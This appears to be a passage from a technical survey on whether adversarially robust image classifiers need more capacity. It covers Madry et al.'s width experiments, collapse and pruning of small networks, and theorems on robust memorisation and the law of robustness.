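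Here *k* is much smaller than *d*. For example, with *k* = 1 and *d* = 100, the target depends on a single weighted sum of 100 inputs. The attacker can add a vector of length at most ε to the input, and the loss is the squared error. The theorem also assumes that the target and the *k* relevant coordinates are statistically independent of the remaining coordinates.

Under these conditions, the *k* directions are enough for the best possible robust predictor. The proof starts from any predictor *f* and builds a new one, *h*, by averaging *f* over the irrelevant coordinates:

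1. Allow the attacker to change only the *k* relevant coordinates. This cannot increase the error of *f*.
2. Replace *f* with *h*. For any fixed change to the relevant coordinates, the squared error of an average is at most the average squared error, so the error does not increase.
3. Allow the attacker to change all the coordinates again. This makes no difference, because *h* ignores the others.

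The error of *h* under attack is therefore no higher than that of *f*. This suggests training in two stages. Standard training of the first layer finds the *k* directions, and adversarial training then adjusts only the second layer. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that the number of examples and neurons needed for the second stage does not depend on *d*. Their general bounds grow quickly with *k* and with the attack budget, but fewer examples and neurons may be enough.

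They tested the idea with 100 inputs, 100 neurons and one relevant direction. Adversarially training all layers from a random start gave a higher error under attack than first finding the direction by standard training. They attribute this to the network failing to reduce the dimension when every layer is trained adversarially. If something similar happens in image networks, a high κ could be a side effect of adversarial training rather than a requirement of the robust task. However, their experiments measured error, not κ, and they leave open what representation a network learns when all its layers train adversarially.

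The theorem does not cover CIFAR-10 classification under the usual attacks. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues show that it can fail if the relevant coordinates are correlated with the others, as neighbouring pixels are, or if the attack budget uses the ℓ∞ norm. In their counterexamples, the target is linear and the best robust linear predictor uses a different direction from the standard one. This shows that the best direction can change, but not that robustness needs more directions, since any linear predictor uses just one.

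Image networks also differ from multi-index models in how far an attack can move their features. In a multi-index model, a change of length ε moves each of the *k* coordinates by at most ε. Su and colleagues found that an attack on a standard ResNet-18 can move an image's features close to those of another class. Retraining the final layer cannot separate an attacked cat from a clean dog if their features are nearly the same, so the earlier layers also have to change. They may not have to produce more dimensions, since the AFD network of Bashivan and colleagues had only 12 and was about as robust as an adversarially trained network.

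## The capacity claim in Madry et al.

Madry et al. based their capacity claim on network size and did not measure how many dimensions the features occupied. They argued that a robust classifier can need a more complicated decision boundary than a standard one, then trained networks of different widths against the same attack. Wider networks fitted the perturbed training images much better, and the smallest learned nothing useful. Later experiments suggest that those small networks failed mainly because training did not find a robust solution, since networks of the same size can be robust.

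### Why a robust boundary can be more complicated

A standard classifier has to put each training point on the correct side of its decision boundary. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an attacker can move a point anywhere in a square of side 2ε centered on it, so a robust classifier has to keep the whole square on the correct side. Madry et al. illustrate this with a drawing where a straight line separates two sets of points but cuts through some of the squares around them, and only a winding boundary separates the squares.

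A small example has the same property. Class A has points at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and class B has one point at (2, 1). The line *y* = 0.5 separates them. If ε is 0.75, the squares around the A points reach up to *y* = 0.75 and the square around the B point reaches down to *y* = 0.25, so this line no longer separates the classes' squares, and no other straight line does either. The points (0, 0.75) and (4, 0.75) lie in the A squares. If both are on the A side of a line, so is their midpoint, (2, 0.75), but the midpoint lies in the B square.

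The squares do not overlap, so a robust classifier exists. One example assigns a point to class B when this score is positive:

$$s(x,y)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2-x)=1-|x-2|$$

The score is at least 0.25 throughout the B square and at most −0.25 throughout the A squares. Computing it takes two hidden units, while the line needs none. One hidden unit is not enough, because its boundary would still be a straight line.

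With a budget below 0.5, the original line is already robust. Between 0.5 and 1, a robust classifier needs a bent boundary, and above 1 the squares overlap, so no classifier is robust on all three points. The bent boundary depends only on *x* and the line only on *y*, so robustness here requires a more complicated function but no extra input directions. The geometric argument is therefore about expressive power, and later theorems make it precise under specific assumptions. It does not imply that a robust network's features must spread over more dimensions.

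### The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, followed by a hidden layer of 64 units. Mądry and colleagues doubled all three numbers four times, which gave 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units in the largest network. Each doubling roughly quadruples the number of weights. The connections into the hidden layer alone grow from 12,544 to about 3.2 million. The adversary could change each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

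They published the MNIST results as curves. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with the same five sizes and the same budget, and gave exact values:

| Width | Standard training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 98.25% | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| 2 | 98.72% | 11.35% | 11.35% |
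| 4 | 99.07% | 98.15% | 91.38% |
| 8 | 99.20% | 98.85% | 93.51% |
| 16 | 99.31% | 99.02% | 94.65% |

The two smallest adversarially trained networks had an accuracy of 11.35%, which is the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so they were labelling every image as a 1. With standard training, both classified more than 98% of clean digits correctly. Almost all the benefit of size came from avoiding this collapse. Going from width 4 to width 16 multiplied the number of weights by about 16 and added only three percentage points of robust accuracy.

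For CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues compared a ResNet with a version whose layers were ten times wider, using a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. They trained each architecture separately on clean images, on examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues), and on PGD examples. The training loss in the table is measured on the images each network was trained on.

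| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM attack | PGD attack | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Standard | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| FGSM | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| PGD | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

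One of the paper's five observations is that the min-max loss falls as capacity grows. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, widening the network reduced this loss under PGD training by a factor of about 50, from 1.11 to 0.0218. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 33% and 98% for the correct class of a perturbed training image. Robust accuracy on test images rose by only 2.1 points, while clean accuracy rose by 7.9. The extra width therefore let the network fit its perturbed training images almost perfectly, but it still misclassified more than half of the perturbed test images. With only two network sizes, the experiment can't show whether the benefit grows steadily with width or levels off.

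FGSM training gave no robustness to PGD at either width. The FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, which should not happen if the attack makes images harder to classify. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to build the perturbation, and the network can learn to recover the label from the perturbation. The wider network did this slightly better. The problem is milder for smaller perturbation budgets, because FGSM then finds examples close to those that PGD finds.

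Mądry and colleagues also observed that greater capacity and stronger training attacks make adversarial examples less likely to transfer, that is, to fool a network other than the one they were built against. On CIFAR-10, the evidence for the effect of capacity is weak. They attacked a simple and a wide PGD-trained network, each with examples built against a second copy trained from different starting weights. Accuracy was 57.7% for the simple network and 64.2% for the wide one. But the wide network was also more accurate on clean images, and each figure is about 73% of that network's clean accuracy. With standard training, accuracy in the same test fell from 6.6% to 0.0% as width increased. Stronger training attacks made a much larger difference than width.

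### An earlier test with Inception v3

Kurakin and colleagues had already varied network width on ImageNet. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolution of Inception v3, a large image classifier, by factors from 0.5 to 2, and trained each version with and without adversarial examples. Wider versions were also more accurate on clean images, so they measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy.

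With adversarial training, this ratio rose consistently with width under one-step attacks and approached 1 at twice the normal width. Under iterative attacks, which take many small steps as PGD does, it usually rose with width but never came close to 1. Making the network deeper by adding two blocks raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 74.5% to 75.6% under a one-step attack with a budget of 8/255.

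These networks were robust only to weak attacks. The adversarially trained network of normal size got 74.5% of images right under that one-step attack but only 3.0% under an iterative attack with the same perturbation limit. Training on iterative examples did not help, and Kurakin and colleagues suggested that much larger models might be necessary. Madry and colleagues then showed that multi-step training could work, though on much smaller images.

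### Whether capacity alone helps

The observation "capacity alone helps" has caused the most disagreement. Mądry and colleagues meant that a larger network is more robust to one-step attacks even after standard training, especially when the perturbation budget is small. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the wide network's accuracy under FGSM was 5.2 percentage points higher than the smaller network's.

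In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) tested this with a stronger attack. They trained convolutional networks of different widths on clean images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each width, they measured the share of correctly classified images that the network still classified correctly under attack. This share rose with width for FGSM and PGD but not for the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which optimises an objective based on the network's scores instead of following the gradient of the training loss. They concluded that extra capacity brings no real robustness.

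Their explanation is that the gradient of the loss shrinks as networks get wider, which hampers attacks that rely on it. A small gradient can just mean that the network is very confident, and the decision boundary may be no further away. However, the comparison is not entirely even, because their CW attack used the ℓ2 norm, and such attacks normally look for the smallest change that works, with no fixed budget. A high success rate is then less informative than the size of the changes.

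In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion. He trained 26 small convolutional networks, with roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000 parameters, on clean images from three datasets. Larger networks generally did better under FGSM and 20-step PGD, but the advantage levelled off and some large networks were less robust than smaller ones. His main measure averages clean and robust accuracy, so part of the trend comes from better clean accuracy. The trend was weaker when he divided by clean accuracy.

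Other results suggest the opposite. Kurakin and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, networks of intermediate width were the most robust. *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that removing parts of a standard network, even a single filter, can make it more robust. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) recommends starting with small, regularised models because they keep much of their clean accuracy under attack.

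At the usual perturbation budgets, these differences matter little. Ye and colleagues' standard MNIST networks had 0.00% accuracy under PGD at every width, as did their standard ResNets on CIFAR-10. Widening a simpler CIFAR-10 network sixteenfold raised accuracy only from 0.01% to 0.93%. Capacity alone may help against weak attacks or small budgets, but none of these experiments shows that it can replace adversarial training.

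### Why the smallest networks collapsed

Mądry and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of capacity. In their account, a small network can gain robustness only by giving up accuracy on clean images, and in the extreme case it always predicts the same class, a prediction that no attack can change.

Too little expressive power can indeed have this effect, as the three-point example shows. Suppose we train a linear score *ux* + *vy* + *b* with ε = 0.75 and give the two classes equal weight. The attacker can reduce the score in favour of the correct class by 0.75(|*u*| + |*v*|) at every point. Averaged over the two classes, what remains is

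$$\frac{v}{2}-0.75\,(|u|+|v|)$$

This is negative unless *u* and *v* are both zero. Because the logistic loss is convex, the average loss is lowest when both weights are zero, so the best linear model ignores its input. A line can still separate the clean points perfectly, and two hidden units would be enough for a robust solution. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, proved more generally that for any linear classifier, a large enough budget makes a constant prediction optimal.

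The theorem does not apply to deep networks, which can also collapse because optimisation fails. Robust weights may exist, but training may not find them. Liu and colleagues describe one way this happens. A ReLU unit is dead if it outputs zero for every training image. Adversarial training favours dead units because no perturbation can change their output. If every unit in a layer dies, the later layers receive the same input for every image, and no gradient reaches the earlier layers. The network is then stuck making the same prediction for every image. Liu and colleagues report that this usually happens when the network is narrow and the budget is large. The small MNIST networks failed under these conditions.

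#### Small networks obtained by pruning

Ye and colleagues found that some networks of the smallest size are robust, so the collapse is not due to a lack of expressive power. They adversarially trained a wider network while forcing a set share of its filters to zero, then removed those filters, which left a network with the same layers and widths as one of the small networks.

Pruning the width-4 MNIST network to width 1 gave 96.22% clean accuracy and 89.41% accuracy under PGD. Training the width-1 network directly gave 11.35% for both. Pruning from width 8 instead gave 97.31% and 92.16%. The network pruned from width 4 also kept 89.63% accuracy under an ℓ∞ version of the CW attack, so its robustness is not specific to PGD. A network with layers of two filters, four filters and 64 hidden units can therefore classify digits robustly.

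Ye and colleagues conclude that training such a small network from scratch is extremely difficult, but their results include some successes. They trained the smallest network with seven ways of choosing the starting weights and three optimisers, ten times for each combination. Nineteen of the 21 combinations collapsed in every run. With the Adam optimiser and uniformly distributed starting weights, the network averaged 78.86% clean accuracy and 70.47% robust accuracy, which is possible only if at least eight of the ten runs did not collapse.

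With another type of starting weights, one of ten runs succeeded, and the average accuracy was 19.68% clean and 19.02% robust. If the other nine runs stayed at 11.35% on both measures, the successful run reached about 94.7% clean and 88.1% robust, close to the pruned network. They describe the accuracy in both cases as much worse than after pruning, but the averages are low largely because they include the failed runs.

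They also tried initializing a small network with part of a larger network's initial weights, without pruning. This failed every time at width 1. At width 2, it failed with weights from the width-4 and width-16 networks but worked with weights from the width-8 network, giving 97.36% clean and 90.19% robust accuracy. Changing only the initial weights can therefore take a network of this size from complete failure to over 90% robust accuracy.

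Network size still affected robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and narrower versions, down to one sixteenth of its width. The full-width network reached 49.31% robust accuracy. The narrowest did not collapse, and reached 34.40% when trained directly and 37.90% when pruned from a network twice as wide, so pruning closed less than a quarter of the gap. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real limit on what the narrow network can compute, although pruning also may not have produced the best narrow network.

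Other pruning studies suggest that a large network helps during training even if the final network is small. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) reports that subnetworks taken from a large adversarially trained network were more robust than subnetworks trained adversarially from scratch. In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020), small networks started from better weights when an automatic method chose what to prune, but not when the experimenters fixed the pruned structure in advance.

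#### Warm starts and a gradually raised budget

Changing only the training schedule is another way to separate optimisation from expressive power. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) kept the network the same and varied the budget. On MNIST, adversarial training from random weights failed to reduce the loss for budgets above about 0.35. When they trained at 0.3 and then continued at 0.4 for five epochs, the network reached 98% clean accuracy and 90% under PGD with a budget of 0.4. Raising the budget gradually from zero gave 98% and 91%. Starting from the weights of a network with standard training did not help.

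The network could therefore fit the larger perturbations all along. However, training also worked at budgets of 0.5 or more, where an attacker can turn every image a uniform grey and no classifier should do better than guessing. PGD must have missed successful attacks at those budgets, and it may have overestimated robustness at 0.4 too.

Liu and colleagues also raised the budget gradually and tested the resulting networks with more attacks. For the widest MNIST network at a budget of 0.4, raising the budget gradually instead of keeping it constant lowered the error from 8.58% to 6.64% under PGD, and from 19.58% to 16.78% under Square Attack, which does not use gradients. The gradual increase helped even though this network did not collapse with a constant budget. Liu and colleagues argue that small networks need a gradual increase even more, because they are more likely to have dead layers,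 and that many small networks have robust solutions that training at a constant budget misses.

### How much of its capacity the robust network used

Mądry and colleagues examined the weights of their robust MNIST networks, but not the feature dimensions. Adversarial training left only three of the 32 first-layer filters in use, each with a single nonzero weight. A filter like this only rescales the image, and together with its bias and the ReLU it acts as a threshold that discards dark pixels. The standard network did not show this pattern.

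Two thresholds are enough to cancel the attack on pixels that are purely black or white. For a pixel value *x*, the combination

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.3)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.7)}{0.4}$$

is 0 for any value up to 0.3 and 1 for any value from 0.7. With a budget of 0.3, a black pixel always gives 0 and a white one always gives 1. Even the smallest MNIST network has the two first-layer filters this requires. It does not protect the grey pixels at the edges of a digit, since an attacker can push a value of 0.5 all the way to either output. When Mądry and colleagues built features of this kind into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

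The robust network used less than a tenth of the filters in this layer, even though adversarial training had failed on the two narrowest networks. So a method can need a large network to train successfully and still leave most of a layer unused. Other datasets may differ, because thresholds work unusually well on MNIST digits, which are almost black and white. On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues found that an adversarially trained VGG-16 had fewer zero weights than a standard one, which suggests that it used more of its capacity.

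## Theorems on the network size that robustness requires

The pruned MNIST networks were robust at a size where direct training usually failed, so failed training runs do not show how small a robust network can be. Theorems can set limits that hold for any training method, but the limits depend on the task. Fitting *n* training images takes only about √*n* parameters. Fitting a ball around each image can take more, depending on the size of the balls. Being robust on new images can take a number of parameters exponential in the number of pixels. These results concern network size and expressive power, and none requires the penultimate-layer features to spread over many directions.

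Below, *n* is the number of training examples, *d* the number of values in each input, and *p* the number of parameters. For CIFAR-10, *n* = 50,000 and *d* = 3,072, so *nd* is about 1.54 × 10⁸. Most of the theorems leave constants and logarithmic factors unspecified, so the CIFAR-10 figures only indicate scale.

### Fitting the training points

The VC dimension of a ReLU network with *p* parameters is at most of order *p*². A network that can fit any labels on *n* points needs a VC dimension of at least *n*, so *p* must be at least of order √*n*. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that roughly √*n* parameters are also enough if the points are not too close together. For CIFAR-10, √*n* is about 224, and the network also needs weights to connect the first layer to the 3,072 inputs.

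Such a network would be impractical because its weights need extreme precision. With two classes, 50,000 arbitrary labels contain 50,000 bits, so each of 224 parameters would have to store over 200 bits, compared with the usual 32. Vardi and colleagues proved that networks this small cannot avoid needing such precision. But even at ordinary precision, a ResNet-18 has far more parameters than it needs to fit its training images. If a robust network needs to be that large, the reason must be something other than fitting those images.

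### Fitting a ball around each point

Robust memorisation, the task Mądry and colleagues illustrated with squares, means giving the correct label at every point within a set distance of each training image. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that this can take much more expressive power than fitting the images alone. They considered architectures that can fit any *n* points in *d* dimensions that are more than 2δ apart, with any two-class labels, and keep the label constant within distance δ of each point. Such an architecture has a VC dimension of at least about *nd*/2, while one that only fits the points can have a VC dimension of order *n* log *n*. For CIFAR-10's training set, these are about 77 million and 540,000.

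The proof constructs *nd*/2 points that the architecture must be able to label in every possible way:

1. Place *n*/2 clusters far apart. Each cluster has *d* points very close together, each shifted slightly from the cluster's centre along a different input coordinate.
2. Give all the points arbitrary labels. Within each cluster, a flat boundary separates the two labels.
3. Place a ball of radius δ on each side of that boundary, so that one contains the cluster's positive points and the other its negative points. This is possible because the balls are much larger than the cluster, so their surfaces are almost flat there.
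4. The *n* balls do not overlap, so the architecture can label each ball correctly, and therefore every point inside it.

The two balls in each cluster almost touch, and the result depends on this. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, studied how the requirement changes with the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\text{radius of the balls}}{\text{half the smallest distance between differently labelled points}}$$

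The balls shrink to points as ρ approaches 0, and the closest ones touch at ρ = 1. Kim and colleagues showed that the VC argument gives a minimum of order √(*nd*) parameters once ρ reaches √(1 − 1/*d*), which is 0.9998 for CIFAR-10. For smaller ρ, the minimum is of order √(*n*/(1 − ρ²)), which at ρ = 0.5 is only 15% more than √*n*. Even √(*nd*) is only about 12,400 for CIFAR-10, because a deep network's VC dimension can grow with the square of its parameter count.

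### How the requirement grows with the ratio

A separate argument about the first hidden layer gives a stronger bound for most ratios. Kim and colleagues constructed a dataset that a network can robustly memorise only if its first hidden layer has at least ρ² · min(*n* − 1, *d*) units. In the simplest case, the origin has one label, and the *d* points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0 have the other.

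Suppose the first layer has *m* units. Changing the input at right angles to all *m* weight vectors does not affect the layer's output. Such changes form a space of at least *d* − *m* dimensions. The squared distances of the *d* unit points from that space add up to at most *m*, so at least one point lies within √(*m*/*d*) of it. If this distance is less than ρ, an attacker can shift that point and the origin until the first layer gives the same output for both, and the network then gives them the same label. Avoiding this requires *m* ≥ ρ²*d*, which for *d* = 3,072 is 31 units at ρ = 0.1 and 768 at ρ = 0.5. Without an attack, one unit is enough, because the coordinates add up to 1 at every unit point and to 0 at the origin.

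The same geometry gives an upper bound on the width needed. A suitable projection onto *m* directions keeps the distance between any two differently labelled points to at least a constant times √(*m*/*d*) of its original value. It does not shrink the balls, since an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the directions that remain. The projected balls stay apart if *m* is a large enough multiple of ρ²*d* and at least of order log *n*. The rest of the network can then work with *m* numbers instead of *d*. When there are more images than input values, the upper and lower bounds on width agree up to logarithmic factors.

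The bounds on the number of parameters agree only for very small balls. The table shows these bounds for the values of *n* and *d* in CIFAR-10, without constants or logarithmic factors. The bounds use ordinary ℓ2 distance, and the parameter count includes every entry in the weight matrices, even zeros.

| ρ | Parameters needed for the hardest datasets | Parameters enough for any dataset |
|---|---|---|
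| 10⁻⁸ | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.001 | 3,300 | 15,000, with an arbitrarily small share of errors in each ball |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 47 million |
| 0.5 | 2.4 million | 29 billion |

Robustness to very small changes thus requires no extra parameters, and the requirement rises with ρ. But the bounds are too far apart to determine whether a ResNet-18 is large enough. Even as ρ approaches 1, the lower bound reaches only about 9.4 million parameters, fewer than the network's 11.17 million. The width condition is also easy for a convolutional network to meet. The first layer of a ResNet-18 applies 64 filters at 1,024 positions, giving 65,536 outputs from only 1,728 weights.

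Depth can replace width to some extent. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, studied networks with fewer than *d* units in every layer. For a fixed width *k*, the largest radius these networks can guarantee shrinks roughly as *n*<sup>−2/*k*</sup>, so a radius that does not depend on *n* needs a width of order log *n*. The networks they construct are extremely deep, with on the order of *nk* log *k* layers. Their impossibility result has such a large constant that, for 50,000 images, it excludes only widths of 1 and 2. It mainly implies that the constant-width networks that fit points with √*n* parameters cannot keep a fixed radius as the dataset grows.

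Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024) proved in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* that, for ℓ∞ attacks, a network narrower than *d* cannot robustly memorize every dataset at every budget below half the class separation. Kim and colleagues later showed that the first layer can need min(*n* − 1, *d*) units at any ratio above one half.

Yu and colleagues also constructed a network that works for every such dataset and budget. Let *x*<sub>i</sub> be a training image with class number *y*<sub>i</sub>, μ the budget and λ the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes. For each training image, the network computes

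$$E_i(x)=y_i-\frac{y_i}{\lambda-2\mu}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i^{j}-x^{j}-\mu)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x^{j}-x_i^{j}-\mu)\Big]$$

*E*<sub>i</sub> equals *y*<sub>i</sub> if no input value has changed by more than μ, and is lower otherwise. Around an image of another class, at least one input value differs from *x*<sub>i</sub> by λ − μ or more, so *E*<sub>i</sub> is zero or negative. The largest *E*<sub>i</sub> is therefore the correct class number for any perturbation within the budget around each image. As μ approaches λ/2, the factor 1/(λ − 2μ) grows without limit, so some weights become very large.

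For CIFAR-10 this network would have 9,217 units per layer, 100,001 layers and about 1.84 billion nonzero parameters. It would use 36,869 parameters for each image, about 12 per input value, because it stores every image separately. A trained network can use what images of the same class have in common, so it may need far fewer parameters.

#### What this implies for feature dimensions

The width theorems set a minimum number of directions, but only for the first layer and the hardest datasets. In the example with the origin and unit points, the first-layer weights must span at least ρ²*d* directions. The theorem on multi-index models excludes such datasets by assumption.

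For the penultimate layer, one dimension is always enough. Suppose a network outputs the correct class number *t*, from 1 to 10, throughout every ball. We can make *t* the only penultimate-layer feature and add a final layer with the scores

$$z_c=c\,t-\frac{c^2}{2}$$

The class whose number is closest to *t* gets the highest score, so the new network predicts the same classes and is just as robust. Its features have one dimension, no matter how many parameters it uses to compute *t*. A lower bound on network size therefore cannot by itself imply a high κ.

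#### Whether training can find these networks

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but finding them can be hard. Yu and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-layer network with two hidden units can robustly memorise a given dataset at a given budget. The proof covers only networks of that size, but it is consistent with the experiments in which small networks had robust weights that training did not find.

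A theorem by Gao and colleagues gives a reason why width helps optimisation. They proved that adversarial training of a sufficiently wide network brings the loss under the training attack close to the lowest robust loss available near the starting weights. For deep ReLU networks, the theorem needs a width of at least order *d*², and *d*² is about 9.4 million for CIFAR-10. Guaranteeing that a robust solution exists near the starting weights can require a width exponential in *d*. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a realistic estimate of how much width is enough.

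### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's universal law of robustness, from 2021, concerns networks that fit noisy training labels while changing slowly everywhere, including far from the training images. It measures the rate of change by the Lipschitz constant:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\ne x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

If *f* has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and equals 1 at an image, it cannot reach zero less than 0.5 away from that image. A low Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees robustness wherever *f* is correct by a large margin.

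*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) sets out the law's assumptions:

- The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label for a given input.
- The model has *p* parameters, whose size is at most polynomial in *n* and *d*. A small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly.
- The inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions.

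Isoperimetry means that slowly changing functions are nearly constant on most inputs. For a function with Lipschitz constant *L*, the condition is

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

where *c* is a constant. Points spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 satisfy it. So do Gaussian points scaled to a typical length of 1.

Even a perfect predictor has a mean squared error of σ² on noisy labels, so a lower training error means that the model has fitted some of the noise. The law states that, with high probability, every model in the class whose training error is at least η below σ² satisfies

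$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim \eta\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. A model with about *n* parameters may fit the noise, but its Lipschitz constant must then be of order √*d*. Keeping the constant low requires about *nd* parameters.

The proof compares how unlikely one function is to fit the noise with how many functions the model can represent:

1. Fix a function with Lipschitz constant *L* before drawing the data. By isoperimetry, its values on random inputs typically differ from their mean by only about *L*/√*d*.
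2. To fit the noise, these small differences must match the random part of the labels. Over *n* examples, the average match is typically of order *L*/√(*nd*), but the fit requires one of order η. The probability of this is at most about exp(−*ndη*²/*L*²), ignoring constants.
3. A model with *p* bounded parameters can represent only about exp(*p*) clearly different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. One of them is likely to fit the noise only if *p* is at least of order *ndη*²/*L*². Solving for *L* gives the law.

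#### Bounded weights and classifiers

The limit on parameter size matters because the third step counts functions. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved that two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear units obey the law up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the size of their weights. Each unit bends the function along a hyperplane. If the function has a low Lipschitz constant, none of these bends can be sharp, because bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel. This limits the number of clearly different functions even when the weights are unbounded.

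Shmalo's bound also holds when it counts distinct hyperplanes instead of units, so extra units that bend the function in the same places do not help. The number of hyperplanes depends on the function the network has learned, which makes it closer to capacity in use than to network size. It still does not count feature dimensions, because the argument about adding a final layer applies here too: *f* itself can be the only feature passed to the last layer.

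The Lipschitz constant is less informative for classifiers. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 divides their Lipschitz constant by 100 and leaves every prediction the same. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore used the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead. For a finite set of classifiers, they define *p* as the logarithm of the set's size. If *p* is at least *n* and one classifier fits the training labels better than any in the set can fit the underlying distribution, its average distance is at most of order √(*p*/(*nd*)). A large average distance therefore again requires about *nd* parameters. They extended the result to ordinary networks using a different measure, based on the gap between scores relative to how fast the scores change.

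### Why a ResNet-18 can fit its perturbed training set

For CIFAR-10, *nd* is about 14 times the number of parameters in a ResNet-18. The neural collapse experiments showed that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 can still eventually classify every perturbed training image correctly. This does not contradict the law, though the ratio might seem to imply that the network is too small to be robust.

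The law allows a fit with fewer than *nd* parameters but limits how smooth it can be. Its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant scales as √(*nd*/*p*), which is 3.7 for a ResNet-18. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 1.74. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, a typical image lies about 13.9 from the average image. On a scale where that distance is 1, the largest attack has a length of about 0.125. A function that equals 1 at an image then keeps its sign under attack as long as its Lipschitz constant is below 8. If we ignore the unknown constants, a function with a Lipschitz constant of 5, for example, could satisfy the law and still be robust at this budget.

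CIFAR-10 also has little label noise, which makes the law's bound small. The bound is multiplied by η, which cannot exceed σ². If 1% of the labels in a two-class version of the task were flipped at random, σ² would be about 0.04 and the bound at most 0.15. The law is therefore much weaker for nearly clean labels than for the random labels in the original conjecture.

*d* may also be too high. Von Berg and colleagues note that if the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the relevant dimension may be that of the surface. Salvatore and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 24 for CIFAR-10 images of one class. With *d* = 24, *nd* is 1.2 million, and a ResNet-18 has more than enough parameters.

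Finally, adversarial training only checks the network within the budget around each training image. The network's output can change abruptly between those regions even if it classifies every perturbed training image correctly. The small networks that Kim and colleagues constructed rely on such abrupt changes. The ResNet-18 that fitted its training set had a robust accuracy below 40% on test images, so its decision boundary passes close to many images outside the training set.

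The law supports part of the capacity claim, because it gives a reason why a larger network can fit data with substantial label noise more smoothly. However, the bound falls only as 1/√*p*, where *p* is the number of parameters. A WideResNet-34-10 has about four times as many parameters as a ResNet-18, which lowers √(*nd*/*p*) from 3.7 to 1.8.

### Robustness on new images

Fitting balls around training images does not guarantee robustness on new images, and the known size requirements for new data are much higher. Li and colleagues proved in 2022 that a network may need to be exponentially large in *d* to be robust on new data, even if a linear classifier separates the clean classes perfectly. Yu and colleagues describe the task as robustly fitting two infinite sets of points that do not overlap.

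The corners of a cube are an example of how such an easy problem can become so hard. A cube in *d* − 1 dimensions has 2<sup>*d*−1</sup> corners, with coordinates of −1 or 1, and each corner gets an arbitrary label of −1 or 1. Each point then gets one more coordinate, equal to 0.1 times its label. The sign of this coordinate gives the correct class for every clean point, so a linear classifier can classify them all correctly.

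An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.2 can set the last coordinate to zero everywhere, which leaves only the corner's position to identify the label. A robust classifier still exists, because any two corners differ by 2 in at least one coordinate. But the labels follow no pattern, so the network has to memorise 2<sup>*d*−1</sup> of them. A network with *p* parameters has a VC dimension of at most order *p*², so for some labellings *p* must be at least of order 2<sup>(*d*−1)/2</sup>. A training set of manageable size would contain only a tiny fraction of the corners, and a moderately sized network could fit the balls around those.

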